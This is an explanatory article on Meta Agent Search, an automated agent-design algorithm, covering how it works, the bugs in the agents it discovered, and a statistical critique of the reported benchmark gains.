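# Meta Agent Search: a fixed AI designer that writes new AI agents

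## Agents, meta agents and the idea of automated design

Meta Agent Search is an algorithm in which one AI program writes other AI programs. A language model uses a description of a task and a record of earlier attempts to write the code of a new problem-solving program. The algorithm tests that program, adds it and its score to the record, and repeats the process. The program that does the writing stays the same throughout. Hu, Lu and Clune, of the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute in Canada, introduced the algorithm in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). They gave a talk on it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and published the paper at ICLR 2025. Both are large machine learning conferences. The programs their search produced scored higher than well-known hand-written ones on tests of mathematics, reading and visual puzzles.

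### A language model and the agent around it

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a trained network that takes in text and returns text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and Meta Agent Search does not change them. An agent is a program that solves a task by calling a language model one or more times, with prompts, tools and control flow around the calls. Hu and colleagues use the terms "foundation model" and "agentic system", while more recent work, such as *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses "backbone model" and "harness". Both pairs of terms distinguish the network from the ordinary code that controls what is sent to it and when.

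Self-Refine, a hand-designed agent from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, shows how much can sit on the code side. Call the model M and the question x. The program first asks M for an answer, y₀. It then sends the question and the answer back to the same model with a different prompt, one that requests criticism, and receives feedback fb₀. A third prompt hands over the question, the answer and the feedback and asks for a better answer, y₁. After that the program loops:

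- fbₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)
- yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The loop ends when the feedback meets a stopping condition or the program reaches its limit, which Madaan and colleagues set at four rounds. The same model writes, critiques and revises the answer without any further training, and the agent consists of three prompts and a loop. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as test-time scaling, which means using more computation when answering to try to get a better answer.

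Whether the extra calls help depends on the task. With GPT-4, Self-Refine raised the share of programs that the model sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%, but it raised the score on mathematics problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic's feedback. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, which gave the reviser nothing to correct. When they supplied an outside signal that an answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics grew to more than five points. Searching over designs is useful because the same model can perform quite differently inside different agents, and a design that helps on one task may do nothing on another.

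Self-Refine is also one of the seven hand-designed agents that Hu and colleagues used as baselines:

- Chain-of-Thought tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
- Self-Consistency (COT-SC) samples five chain-of-thought answers and combines them, by majority vote or by one more call to the model.
- Self-Refine, in their version, allows up to five rounds of revision and stops early if the critic declares the answer correct.
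- LLM Debate gives several copies of the model different roles, such as physics expert and chemistry expert, and has them argue for two rounds.
- Quality-Diversity asks for answers that differ from the earlier ones, over three rounds, and combines them.
- Step-back Abstraction asks for the principles behind a problem before asking for the solution.
- Role Assignment has the model pick a role from a fixed list and then answer in that role.

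Hu and colleagues call these agents "state-of-the-art", but explain that they mean the designs exemplify important practices in the field. Beating all seven is therefore a weaker achievement than holding the record on a benchmark. The comparison is consistent, though, because the researchers rebuilt every baseline in the same small code framework that their discovered agents use.

### Why automate the design

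*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) recounts that, until recently, researchers designed such systems themselves and built their own knowledge of the subject into them. The argument for automating this work draws on the history of AI. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, pointed to computer vision, where researchers spent years hand-coding detectors for edges and textures, such as the well-known HOG and SIFT feature sets, until networks that learned their own features began to do better around 2012. Researchers then automated the design of the networks themselves, and by 2019 automated search had produced record-setting architectures for image classification. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded more broadly from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge.

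Hu and colleagues extend the pattern to agents. That is a reasonable bet, though the two cases are less alike than they seem. Vision networks learned their features through vast numbers of small numerical corrections, based on large collections of images, whereas a run of Meta Agent Search writes 25 or 30 programs. If agent design does follow vision, it will have to rely on something other than large amounts of data, and the natural candidate is what the language model already knows about programming and agents.

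### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, is the name Hu and colleagues gave to the whole research area, of which Meta Agent Search is one algorithm. They frame it as an optimisation problem. If A is the set of agents that a method can represent and E(a) is the score of agent a, the aim is to find

a* = argmax E(a), over all a in A,

that is, the agent with the highest score. Any ADAS method has to settle three things.

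The search space is the set A. It fixes which agents the method could ever produce, however long it runs.

The search algorithm is the procedure for moving through A. Since A is usually enormous, the algorithm has to balance building on designs that already score well against trying unfamiliar ones, or it will get stuck on the first decent idea. In Meta Agent Search, a meta agent carries out the search by reading an archive of earlier agents and their scores and writing a new agent. The meta agent is itself an agent in the sense above, a program that calls a language model. In the original experiments it called GPT-4o, and the agents it wrote called a cheaper model, GPT-3.5.

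Hu and colleagues use the score on a set of validation questions as the evaluation function, E, and keep separate test questions for the final comparison. E could also include cost, speed or safety, but in their experiments it measures only performance, so an agent that makes fifty calls to the model for one extra correct answer counts as an improvement.

Earlier methods differ from Meta Agent Search mainly in what they search over. The narrowest methods change only the agent's prompts. OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), shows a model its past prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step". Hu and colleagues compare Meta Agent Search with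 OPRO. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both a population of prompts and the instructions that tell the model how to rewrite them.

A wider kind of search also covers the connections between steps. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as a call to the model or a web search, and whose edges carry text from one operation to the next. The search rewrites the prompts in the nodes and learns a probability of including each possible edge between agents. It is unclear how much the connections contribute. When *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) tested GPTSwarm against its own method, optimising the graph did more to cut the cost of running the system than to raise its scores, and better prompts contributed more.

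### Why code, and what Turing completeness promises

Hu and colleagues widen the search space further by letting an agent be any Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Their meta agent writes this function, and a framework of under a hundred lines supplies the basics, such as a way to query the model. They argue that code can express any agent design and that people can read it, which helps them inspect and debug the agents the search discovers. Code can also use existing software, including libraries of ready-made agent parts. Language models write code well because they have seen a great deal of it in training, which isn't true of a newly invented graph format.

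That last reason rests on Turing completeness. A programming language is Turing complete if it can express any computation a computer could carry out, given enough time and memory. Python is Turing complete, and an agent is a computation wrapped around calls to a model, so Python can express any agent. Hu and colleagues write in the paper that searching in code "theoretically" allows the discovery of any possible agentic system, and in their ICLR slides they shorten this to "ANY possible agents".

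This is correct as a statement about the search space, and it has some practical consequences. For example, Self-Refine revises an answer until a critic accepts it, but GPTSwarm's graphs can't contain cycles, so no arrangement of edges can represent that loop. A designer would have to lay out a fixed number of revision steps in a row, or put the loop inside one node, where the search over edges can't change it. In Python, the designer can write a loop and a line that breaks out of it.

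Python's Turing completeness doesn't guarantee that the search will find useful agents. The space contains infinitely many programs, nearly all of them useless, and a run looks at a few dozen. Assembly language is Turing complete too, but nobody proposes to search for agents in it. Language models write good Python, and this is a much stronger reason to search in Python than its expressiveness.

Widening the search space also has a drawback. The reviewer in the blog post *review automated design of agentic systems* grants that code is more expressive than a graph and easier to read, but points out that a graph with adjustable edges lets the searcher estimate a gradient, meaning the direction of change that raises the score. Code has no such gradient, so the search relies on the meta agent to guess which change might help. Hu and colleagues would reply that an informed guess from a model that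 knows programming well is better than a gradient step in an unfamiliar format. Settling the question would take experiments, because the answer depends on how good the guesses are.

The search does not always find a better agent. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) adapted an ADAS-style search to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. On the ExploreEQA task, twenty iterations produced nothing better than the starting agent, though better agents may well be possible in Python. On MapGPT, the best agent scored 0.491 on a rerun against 0.469 for the starting agent, with an uncertainty of 0.032, so even that gain could be noise. The paper changed the search procedure considerably, so these results are weak evidence about the original algorithm.

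Another limit, which no search algorithm can remove, is that the code around a model can't add facts without an outside source of information. It can reorganise, check and combine what the model has learned. One sample question in the paper asks for the bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky. If the model has never learned the name Cassiopeia, combining answers from five copies of it won't produce the name either.

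### The benchmarks

Hu and colleagues measured their agents on question sets that other researchers had built for testing language models:

- ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) consists of coloured-grid puzzles: the solver sees a few before-and-after pairs, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid.
- MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) has 250 school-level word problems in each of ten languages.
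- GSM8K is a larger set of grade-school mathematics word problems.
- GSM-Hard is a variant of GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers.
- DROP asks questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or adding, such as which two nationalities had equally many residents in Bahrain. Its F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.
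- GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for someone with a search engine.

Meta Agent Search searched for agents on ARC, MGSM, DROP, MMLU and GPQA. GSM8K and GSM-Hard were used only to test agents it had found on MGSM.

That use of GSM8K and GSM-Hard raises the first of two questions about the algorithm, which is whether a discovered agent keeps its advantage over the baselines with other models and in other subjects. If it does, that would suggest the search had found something general about how to use a language model. If the advantage holds only with GPT-3.5 and the kind of question the agent was selected for, the agent has merely been tuned to them, and the tuning must be repeated for every new model and task. Hu and colleagues report that their agents do keep their advantage, and they call the result surprising.

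The other question is whether a fixed meta agent that makes better agents is improving itself. In recursive self-improvement, a system's gains also raise its ability to make further gains. Since the meta agent is an agent, the search could in principle be applied to it too, and Hu and colleagues list this as future work under the name "higher-order ADAS". Promptbreeder had already let part of its own rewriting procedure evolve, though its search space was far narrower. Meta Agent Search has the widest space available, but it searches only for new agents. Its archive grows and the agents in it get better, while the code, instructions and model that produce them stay the same.

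## How Meta Agent Search writes, tests and stores agents

A run of Meta Agent Search repeats one cycle, 25 times in the ARC experiment and 30 times on each of the other benchmarks. Condensed from the pseudocode of Hu and colleagues, the algorithm is:

```
archive = baseline agents, each with its score
repeat N times:
    agent = meta_agent(main prompt, archive)       # rationale, name, code
    agent = meta_agent(first reflection prompt)    # is it new? is it correct?
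    agent = meta_agent(second reflection prompt)   # check for known mistakes
    score = run agent on the validation questions
    while the run crashes, at most 5 times:
        agent = meta_agent(error message)
        score = run agent on the validation questions
    add (agent, score) to archive
return archive
```

The search returns the whole archive, so choosing which agent to use or report is a separate step.

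*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* gives a more general version of the loop that also covers other systems, such as AutoFlow. It includes a function that selects which part of the archive goes into the meta agent's prompt. Meta Agent Search uses the simplest option, which is to include the whole archive. Later experiments tested whether this helps the meta agent design better agents.

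### What the meta agent reads

The archive starts with hand-designed agents. For ARC, these were five of the baselines (Chain-of-Thought, Self-Consistency, Self-Refine, LLM Debate and Quality-Diversity), which gave the meta agent working programs to imitate from the start. By the last ARC iteration, it was reading up to 29 programs. The initial agents are optional, and in mathematics the search did better when Hu and colleagues ran it from an empty archive.

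The archive of agents found so far is one part of a long prompt. The prompt also gives GPT-4o the role of an expert machine learning researcher, describes the benchmark with a sample question, includes the framework's code and explains the output format. It then instructs GPT-4o to maximise the performance metric by proposing "interestingly new agents". GPT-4o is told to "THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX", look for lessons and stepping stones in the earlier agents, and borrow from academic papers, including papers in other fields.

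The request for interesting agents comes from research on open-endedness, the study of algorithms that keep producing new things instead of settling on one answer. A program can easily check whether a design differs from earlier ones, but most differences are pointless. Like earlier work in the field, Hu and colleagues rely on a language model having learned what people find interesting, which here means novel or worthwhile.

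The prompt contains no definition of "interesting" and no rule for trading novelty against score. Meta Agent Search also doesn't select parents, whereas a typical evolutionary algorithm favours high-scoring agents as parents and has a setting for how strongly to favour them. The balance between building on the current best agent and departing from it instead depends on how GPT-4o interprets a few sentences in the prompt. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the algorithm is relatively simple and suggest borrowing more careful methods of striking that balance.

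### The framework

The short framework that Hu and colleagues supply saves the meta agent from wasting its few attempts on routine code. It has three main parts:

- `Info` is a labelled piece of text. The label records what the text is, which module wrote it and in which round.
- `FM_Module` handles calls to the language model. It has a name, a role, a list of fields that the reply must contain, and a temperature, which sets how random the model's wording is. Given some `Info` objects and an instruction, it assembles the prompt and returns the reply as new `Info` objects. Unless the agent's code sets something else, the model is GPT-3.5 and the role is "helpful assistant".
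- `forward` is the function that the meta agent has to write.

A bare chain-of-thought agent in this framework needs only a few lines:

```
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
    thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo], 'Reason in steps, then answer.')
    return answer
```

The meta agent may put any Python it likes inside `forward`, and it can't touch anything outside.

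The framework doesn't rule out any design, but it makes some much easier to write than others. Adding an expert with its own role takes one line, so a committee takes little code. This may partly explain why the discovered designs look so human, which the reviewer in *review automated design of agentic systems* finds hilarious. The search came up with peer review, editorial boards and committees with assigned roles, and the reviewer calls this an automated rediscovery of how people cooperate to be less wrong. That is a fair description of the results, but the search got a lot of help from its seeds. LLM Debate already had a physics expert arguing with a chemistry expert, and Self-Refine already had a critic.

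People also have to adapt the system to each benchmark. The search loop is the same across tasks, but the ARC agents get two extra tools for running code on the puzzles, although Hu and colleagues write that the implementation differs only in the prompt's descriptive text. In their code repository, they tell users with a new domain to modify the evaluation function, adjust the formatting prompts where necessary, consider adding basic functions for the meta agent to use, and update the domain description.

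### Writing and revising an agent

GPT-4o replies with three fields. "Thought" holds its reasoning about what to try next, the overall idea, and the implementation steps. "Name" holds the design's name, and "code" holds the complete `forward` function. Putting "thought" first makes sense because a language model writes in order and can only use a plan it has already written down.

The output instructions include a section of wrong implementations, which lists mistakes the meta agent might make. Hu and colleagues collected these by hand and found that the section improved the quality of the code. They had to work out where the meta agent might fail and write instructions to prevent it, which is the kind of work the search is meant to save people from doing for task agents.

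GPT-4o then reviews its own proposal in two rounds of self-reflection. In one round, it is prompted to compare the proposal with the archive, propose another design if this one isn't innovative, check for bugs and redundant steps, and choose a name without words like "new" or "improved". In the other, it checks the code against the list of wrong implementations.

Hu and colleagues' claim that the reflections "ensure" novelty is too strong. No code measures how much a new agent differs from the old ones, and GPT-4o checks the novelty of a proposal it has just written. A near-copy with a new name can get through if GPT-4o classifies it as different.

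One of the published examples shows how closely a new agent can follow an old one. In the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, which the search found on GPQA, four experts (physics, chemistry, biology and a science generalist) answer the question separately. Three critics then give feedback on each answer, each expert revises its own, and a last call combines the four, for a total of 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls. The revision instruction matches the one in the paper's Self-Refine code word for word. The critics must also report whether the answer is correct, as the critic in Self-Refine does. In Self-Refine, that report determines when the loop stops, but the peer review agent has no such loop and its code never uses the report. The unused report looks like a leftover from copied code, which is good evidence that the meta agent draws on the archive, though not that the copying produces better agents.

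### Running, repairing and filing it

The finished function runs on validation questions, with GPT-3.5 answering every call. The agent attempts each of the 20 ARC validation puzzles five times to average out some of the randomness in the model's replies. It answers 128 questions once each on DROP, MGSM and MMLU, and 32 questions five times each on GPQA. The agent's score is its average accuracy or F1.

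On ARC, this score is a coarse signal. With GPT-3.5, the baselines solved under a tenth of the test puzzles, which would be fewer than two in a set of 20. Repeating the same 20 puzzles five times reduces noise from the model but not the luck of which puzzles were chosen. The differences between the scores given to the meta agent may therefore come from only one or two puzzles.

Because this step runs code that no person has checked, Hu and colleagues use isolated containers and inspect the agents by hand for harmful behaviour. They think the models they used are very unlikely to write openly malicious code, but warn that badly written code can also be destructive.

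If the function crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and has to fix the code while keeping the same idea, up to five times. The pseudocode doesn't cover what happens if the agent still crashes after that. The meta agent makes three to eight calls to GPT-4o per iteration, counting the first draft, the two reflections and any repairs, which is far fewer than testing the agent takes.

The repair loop only catches errors that stop the program, so it misses functions that run but don't do what they were meant to do. The Divide and Conquer Agent, another of the GPQA examples, is a mild case. It asks the model to break a question into sub-problems and then, according to a comment in the code, assigns each to a specialised expert. In fact, the code assigns them in rotation, so the physics expert gets the first sub-problem on the list even if it is about enzymes. The experts also never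 see the original question. If the model returns the sub-problems as a list instead of a block of text, the code treats this as no sub-problems and goes straight to the final call.

The meta agent receives only a score for each agent, so it can't tell whether a low score comes from a bad idea or from a bug in a good one. Hu and colleagues propose letting it read the logs of each run, which would show where an agent went wrong. The published version adds the agent to the archive with its score and any bugs, and later designs can copy from it.

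### What changes during a run, and what does not

Five things stay the same from the first iteration to the last:

- the weights of both language models;
- the meta agent's prompts, including the reflection prompts and the list of wrong implementations;
- the framework;
- the evaluator, meaning the validation questions and the way of scoring them;
- the rule for the archive, which is to add each new agent and remove none.

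The archive itself changes, and with it the part of the meta agent's prompt that lists the archive. Leaving out the reflections and repairs, with M for the meta agent's model, P for its prompts, E for the evaluator and Aᵢ for the archive after iteration i, the whole process is

- aᵢ = M(P, Aᵢ₋₁)
- Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ plus the pair (aᵢ, E(aᵢ))

M, P and E have no index because they are the same at every step. (M's output is partly random, so the same archive could lead to different agents.)

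The meta agent can therefore get better at designing only through what it reads. This is in-context learning, where a model does better at a task because of the examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Hu and colleagues describe the ARC run this way, as a case of learning to learn. The description fits if GPT-4o writes better agents with 29 examples than with five. But the improvement would be in the archive, so with an empty archive the same meta agent would be the designer it was before the run. Systems with a rewritable meta agent let the search change some of the items on the list above.

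### The best ARC agent, step by step

The agent that scored highest on ARC with GPT-3.5 is called Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent. ARC agents write a Python program that should turn any input grid of the puzzle into its output grid. One of the framework's two extra tools runs a program on the puzzle's example pairs and reports which ones it gets right. The other applies the chosen program to the test grid.

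The agent first has GPT-3.5 write five candidate programs and drops any that fail on every example. Each remaining program then goes through a round of simulated human feedback, receives a comment from each of three critics (an Efficiency Expert, a Readability Expert and a Simplicity Expert), and gets three attempts at refinement. The code sorts the refined programs by how many examples they solve, and GPT-3.5 is given the top three and writes the program that the agent submits.

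| Step | Calls per candidate | Maximum calls |
|---|---|---|
| Write the candidate programs | 1 | 5 |
| Simulated human feedback | 1 | 5 |
| Three expert critics | 3 | 15 |
| Three refinements | 3 | 15 |
| Final decision | – | 1 |
| Total | | 41 |

If k candidates survive the check on the examples, the agent makes 5 + 7k + 1 calls, or between 6 and 41. On a hard puzzle where no candidate gets any example right, the agent skips all the feedback and makes the final decision with only the puzzle. Chain-of-Thought makes one call, and Self-Refine, as printed in the paper, makes at most 11. Scoring the agent on the validation set takes 100 runs, or up to 4,100 calls to GPT-3.5.

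From this description the agent sounds like a careful editorial process, but the printed code does something rather different. Take the three critics. The code passes each critic's title to the module as its name and leaves the role unset. The framework builds the line that tells the model who it is from the role, so all three critics run as a "helpful assistant" with the same instruction. The code then files each critic's feedback in a dictionary under the critic's role. Since the three roles are identical, each comment overwrites the one before, and only the last survives. With five surviving candidates, GPT-3.5 writes 15 expert comments and the agent throws away ten of them. (The peer review agent sets its critics' roles correctly, so this is a bug in one agent and not a limit of the framework.)

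Before each refinement, the agent joins the remaining feedback into one text and runs a line of code whose stated purpose is to avoid redundancy. The line splits the text into words, puts them into a Python set and joins them up again. A set holds only one copy of each item and doesn't keep the items in order, so the refiner receives a jumble in which every word occurs once. Suppose one critic writes "the grid is rotated but the colours are not correct" and another writes "the grid is not rotated but the colours are correct". Both comments produce the same set because they contain the same words, although the first is a complaint about the colours and the second about the rotation.

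The printed code may not exactly match what ran. Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for the appendix, which probably introduced an error in the line that sets up the final decision. That line would crash as printed because it calls the existing refinement module instead of creating a new one. Renaming seems unlikely to have produced the line with the set, though, because that line does something specific and has a comment explaining it.

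### Why the agent works is an open question

Hu and colleagues take this agent as evidence that GPT-3.5 needs a complex feedback mechanism because it is poor at evaluating and refining answers, whereas stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more refinement. Their interpretation is less convincing because the mechanism, as printed, gives the refiner a bag of words instead of sentences. Most of those words come from one critic, one simulated human and the report on the examples.

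The reviewer in *review automated design of agentic systems* doubts the explanation but doesn't discuss the bugs. ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so the reviewer expects the experts' opinions on efficiency and readability to make no difference. The reviewer thinks the Simplicity Expert might help, since a simpler program is less likely to fit the examples by accident and then fail on the test grid. That is reasonable for ARC, and the Simplicity Expert is the critic whose comment survives, but the printed code never tells it to look for simplicity. The reviewer guesses that GPT-4 came up with these experts because its training as a coding assistant rewarded good programming practice, and it applied the same habits when asked for an agent that writes code.

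A simpler explanation is that the agent gets many tries and can check them exactly. It can write five programs, refine each three times and test all 20 on the puzzle's examples before answering. Even if the feedback were useless, this would probably work better than a single attempt. The jumbled words may still help a little, since "rotated" is a useful hint even without its sentence, and the refiner also has the puzzle and the earlier program.

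An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time and measures how the score changes, could help show why the agent scores well. The reviewer asks for one that removes or replaces the experts, which would take little compute compared with the original search. Two other ablations would also be useful. One would replace the jumbled feedback with an empty string while keeping the number of refinements the same, and the other would fix the line of code with the set so that the feedback arrives intact. If the score stayed the same without feedback, "structured feedback" would describe only how the agent was meant to work. The paper reports the agent's measured score but contains no ablation of it. GPT-4o wrote the agent's name and rationale before anyone had run it, so they can't establish why it scores well.

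### Earlier agents as stepping stones

Hu and colleagues report that the winning agent combines ideas from four earlier iterations. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote a design that generates several chain-of-thought answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs used this pattern. Iteration 5 added diverse kinds of feedback, iteration 11 added experts who judge particular traits, such as efficiency and simplicity, and iteration 12 added simulated human feedback. Hu and colleagues compare this combination to crossover in evolution, where offspring inherit parts from different parents.

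Hu and colleagues' main point is that an archive that keeps every agent leaves weak ones available in case some part of them turns out to be useful. The ideas from iterations 5, 11 and 12 didn't score well when they first appeared. A search that kept only its best agent so far would have discarded them, and the meta agent could not have combined them later. This is an old argument in open-endedness research, and the paper cites several earlier systems that depended on such stepping stones.

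The sequence is fairly clear, and the peer review agent's leftovers show that GPT-4o copies from the material it is given. It is less clear whether the stepping stones were necessary, because the account comes from looking back over one run and noticing which ideas recur. GPT-4o's training had covered critics, expert roles and voting, and the seeds contained versions of all three, so the model might have written the winning agent without iterations 5, 11 and 12. One could test this by deleting those three entries from the archive and rerunning the rest of the search several times.

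The account also assumes that the inherited parts contribute to how the winning agent works. The pattern from iteration 3 clearly does, since the code generates several programs, refines them and chooses among the best. The experts from iteration 11 remain only as titles that the code never sends to the model, and the human-like feedback from iteration 12 remains only as loose wording. GPT-4o may have taken these two ideas from the archive, but the agent as printed hardly uses them.

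## What the search gained on its own test tasks

The results are a historical record of what the search did for one weak model. Hu and colleagues ran their searches in 2024, with agents that called gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a version of GPT-3.5 from January of that year. A newer small model replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT that July, a month before the paper first appeared, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024). In a note in *simple-evals*, a public library of test code and results that the paper cites, OpenAI describes two of the benchmarks, MGSM and DROP, as saturated for its newer models, meaning that those models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

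### The scores

For ARC, Hu and colleagues used only puzzles with grids of at most five by five cells, taken from the public set labelled easy. They kept 60 of these for the final test, and each agent tried each puzzle five times. After 25 iterations, the best discovered agent succeeded in 41 of 300 attempts (13.7%), and the best baseline, Self-Consistency, succeeded in 24 (8.0%).

The test sets for DROP, MGSM and MMLU each had 800 questions, which every agent answered once. The GPQA test set had 166 questions from the benchmark's "diamond" subset, which every agent answered five times.

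| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | OPRO (prompt only) | Meta Agent Search | Gain over hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Self-Consistency, 8.0 ± 3.2 | – | 13.7 ± 3.9 | 5.7 ± 5.0 |
| DROP (F1) | Role Assignment, 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 1.2 |
| MGSM | LLM Debate, 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 14.4 ± 4.9 |
| MMLU | Self-Consistency, 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 3.7 ± 4.5 |
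| GPQA | Self-Refine, 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 3.0 ± 4.5 |

The margins in the last column combine the two published intervals (the square root of the sum of their squares) and do not appear in the paper. This method assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. The gains on DROP and MGSM are much larger than their margins, and the gain on ARC only just exceeds its own. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are smaller than their margins, so the data are compatible with no gain on either. Hu and colleagues write that the search found superior agents in every domain, which is true of the measured scores, but only the gains on DROP and MGSM are secure.

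The comparison with OPRO, which changes only prompts, shows the same pattern. Meta Agent Search led OPRO by 10.3 points on DROP and 22.8 on MGSM, but by only 2.0 on MMLU and 1.7 on GPQA, well inside the margins of error. Hu and colleagues take the comparison as support for searching over whole programs. The results support this for mathematics and reading, but on the two multiple-choice exams, changing the prompt worked about as well as changing the program. The paper also gives no settings for OPRO, such as the number of prompts it tried, so it is hard to tell how close OPRO came to its best performance.

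Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains were uneven because GPT-3.5 often lacks the knowledge that MMLU and GPQA questions call for. In mathematics and reading, they think, the model has what it needs but miscalculates or makes things up, and a well-designed agent can catch those errors. The GPQA scores fit this explanation, since Step-back Abstraction scored 26.9% and guessing among the four options would earn 25%. The explanation also implies that the gap on MMLU and GPQA should widen with models that know more. Hu and colleagues expect this too, but they tried stronger models only on ARC.

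### What the intervals cover

The published intervals are 95% bootstrap intervals. A program randomly draws a new list from an agent's results, equal in length to the original, in which some results can repeat and others can be left out. It averages the new list, repeats the process many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. The interval depends on what counts as one result.

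On ARC, the published interval appears to treat all 300 attempts as separate pieces of evidence. For independent attempts with a success rate of 13.7%, the standard formula gives

1.96 × √(0.137 × 0.863 / 300) ≈ 0.039,

which is the ±3.9 points in the paper. But there are only 60 different puzzles. An agent that solves a puzzle once will probably solve it again, so its second attempt at the same puzzle carries less information than a first attempt at another. In the extreme case, where an agent always solves a given puzzle or always fails it, the five attempts are worth one, and the same formula with 60 in place of 300 gives ±8.7. The right figure lies somewhere between 3.9 and 8.7. A gain of 5.7 points that barely cleared its margin before would no longer clear it if the attempts are at all strongly linked.

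A simple fix is to resample whole puzzles, each with all its attempts. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post by the job site's engineers, recommends resampling inputs in this way after comparing five methods of handling repeated runs on simulated data. Comparing the agents puzzle by puzzle would be better still, since the baselines faced the same 60 puzzles. That would remove much of the luck of which puzzles were in the test, and might well be enough to support the ARC result. The published table gives only averages, which aren't enough for either analysis.

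GPQA has the same problem. Its margin of ±3.2 matches what 830 independent answers would give, but the answers come from only 166 questions, so the margin could be as wide as ±7.2. The result was already too uncertain to use at ±3.2.

MGSM has a less obvious version of it. The 800 test questions are versions of at most 250 different problems, most of them in several languages. If success depended entirely on the problem and not at all on the language, the margin on the gain would grow from 4.9 points to about 8.6. The measured gain of 14.4 survives that. (Some validation problems probably also turn up in the test set in another language. This matters less than it would in ordinary training, because the meta agent only ever receives an average score from the validation questions.)

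The DROP intervals look too narrow for another reason. A margin of ±0.8 on an average over 800 questions implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between single-question scores, so most answers would have to earn partial credit near the average of 79. But DROP answers are usually a number or a short name, so they tend to be either right or wrong. If every answer scored either 0 or 100, the margin would be ±2.8 on the discovered agent's score and about ±4.3 on the gain. The gain of 13.6 exceeds its margin under either assumption.

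However they are computed, these intervals estimate only how one finished agent's score would change with other questions or other replies from GPT-3.5. They don't cover variation between repeated searches. Someone planning to use Meta Agent Search on a new task would want to know how good the agent from a fresh run would be, but the paper reports only one standard run per benchmark, which is too few to estimate that.

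### Picking the best of 25

Another weakness of the ARC result is that the top scores are probably too high. Hu and colleagues scored every discovered agent on the 60 test puzzles and presented the three with the highest scores as the top agents. An agent with the highest of many noisy scores is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Picking a winner on the validation puzzles and running only that agent on the test would have given an unbiased estimate for it, although 20 validation puzzles would have allowed only a rough choice.

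A calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the search achieved nothing, and all 25 designs had a true accuracy of 8%, the same as the best baseline's score. With 300 independent attempts, each design's measured accuracy would scatter around 8% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The largest of 25 such measurements lies on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best design would measure

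8 + 1.97 × 1.57 ≈ 11%.

A useless search would therefore have shown a gain of about three points, but the actual gain was 5.7. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the luckiest of the 25 would reach 13.7% is between 1% and 2%, so this kind of luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The weak assumption is again that the attempts are independent. If each design always solved its own small set of puzzles and always failed the rest, and the sets differed between designs, the best of 25 equally good designs would score about 15% on average, more than the real winner did. The real designs were presumably far from this extreme, because some puzzles are easier than others for every design.

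Self-Consistency's 8.0% is also a selected score, the best of five baseline scores that range from 4.0% to 8.0% and average 6.3%. That spread is no wider than chance would produce if all five baselines were equally good. Self-Consistency may therefore have been lucky too, though picking the best of five inflates a score less than picking the best of 25.

For the other benchmarks, the paper doesn't say how Hu and colleagues chose the agent they report. If they used test scores there as well, the best of 30 equally good designs would score three to four points above its true accuracy on MGSM, MMLU and GPQA. That would be enough to produce all of the gains on MMLU and GPQA, and about a quarter of the gain on MGSM.

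### The run with an empty archive

Hu and colleagues also ran the search on the four question-answering benchmarks starting with no hand-designed agents in the archive. They wanted to test their argument that code makes it easy to build on existing human work. If it does, the search should perform worse without that work.

The unseeded search's score fell on three benchmarks, from 79.4 to 73.9 on DROP, from 69.6 to 68.5 on MMLU and from 34.6 to 32.7 on GPQA. Only the fall on DROP is larger than the uncertainty. All three scores still beat the seven hand-designed agents, although the GPQA score is slightly below OPRO's 32.9. On MGSM the score rose from 53.4 to 67.5, which is the best mathematics result in the paper and 28.5 points above LLM Debate.

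Hu and colleagues suggest that the meta agent explored more widely in its 30 iterations without ready-made patterns, and that mathematics rewards varied approaches to reasoning. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The unseeded search did worse on reading comprehension, so their explanation also requires variety to help more in mathematics than it does there. They could have checked whether the meta agent explored more widely by comparing how varied the designs were in the two runs.

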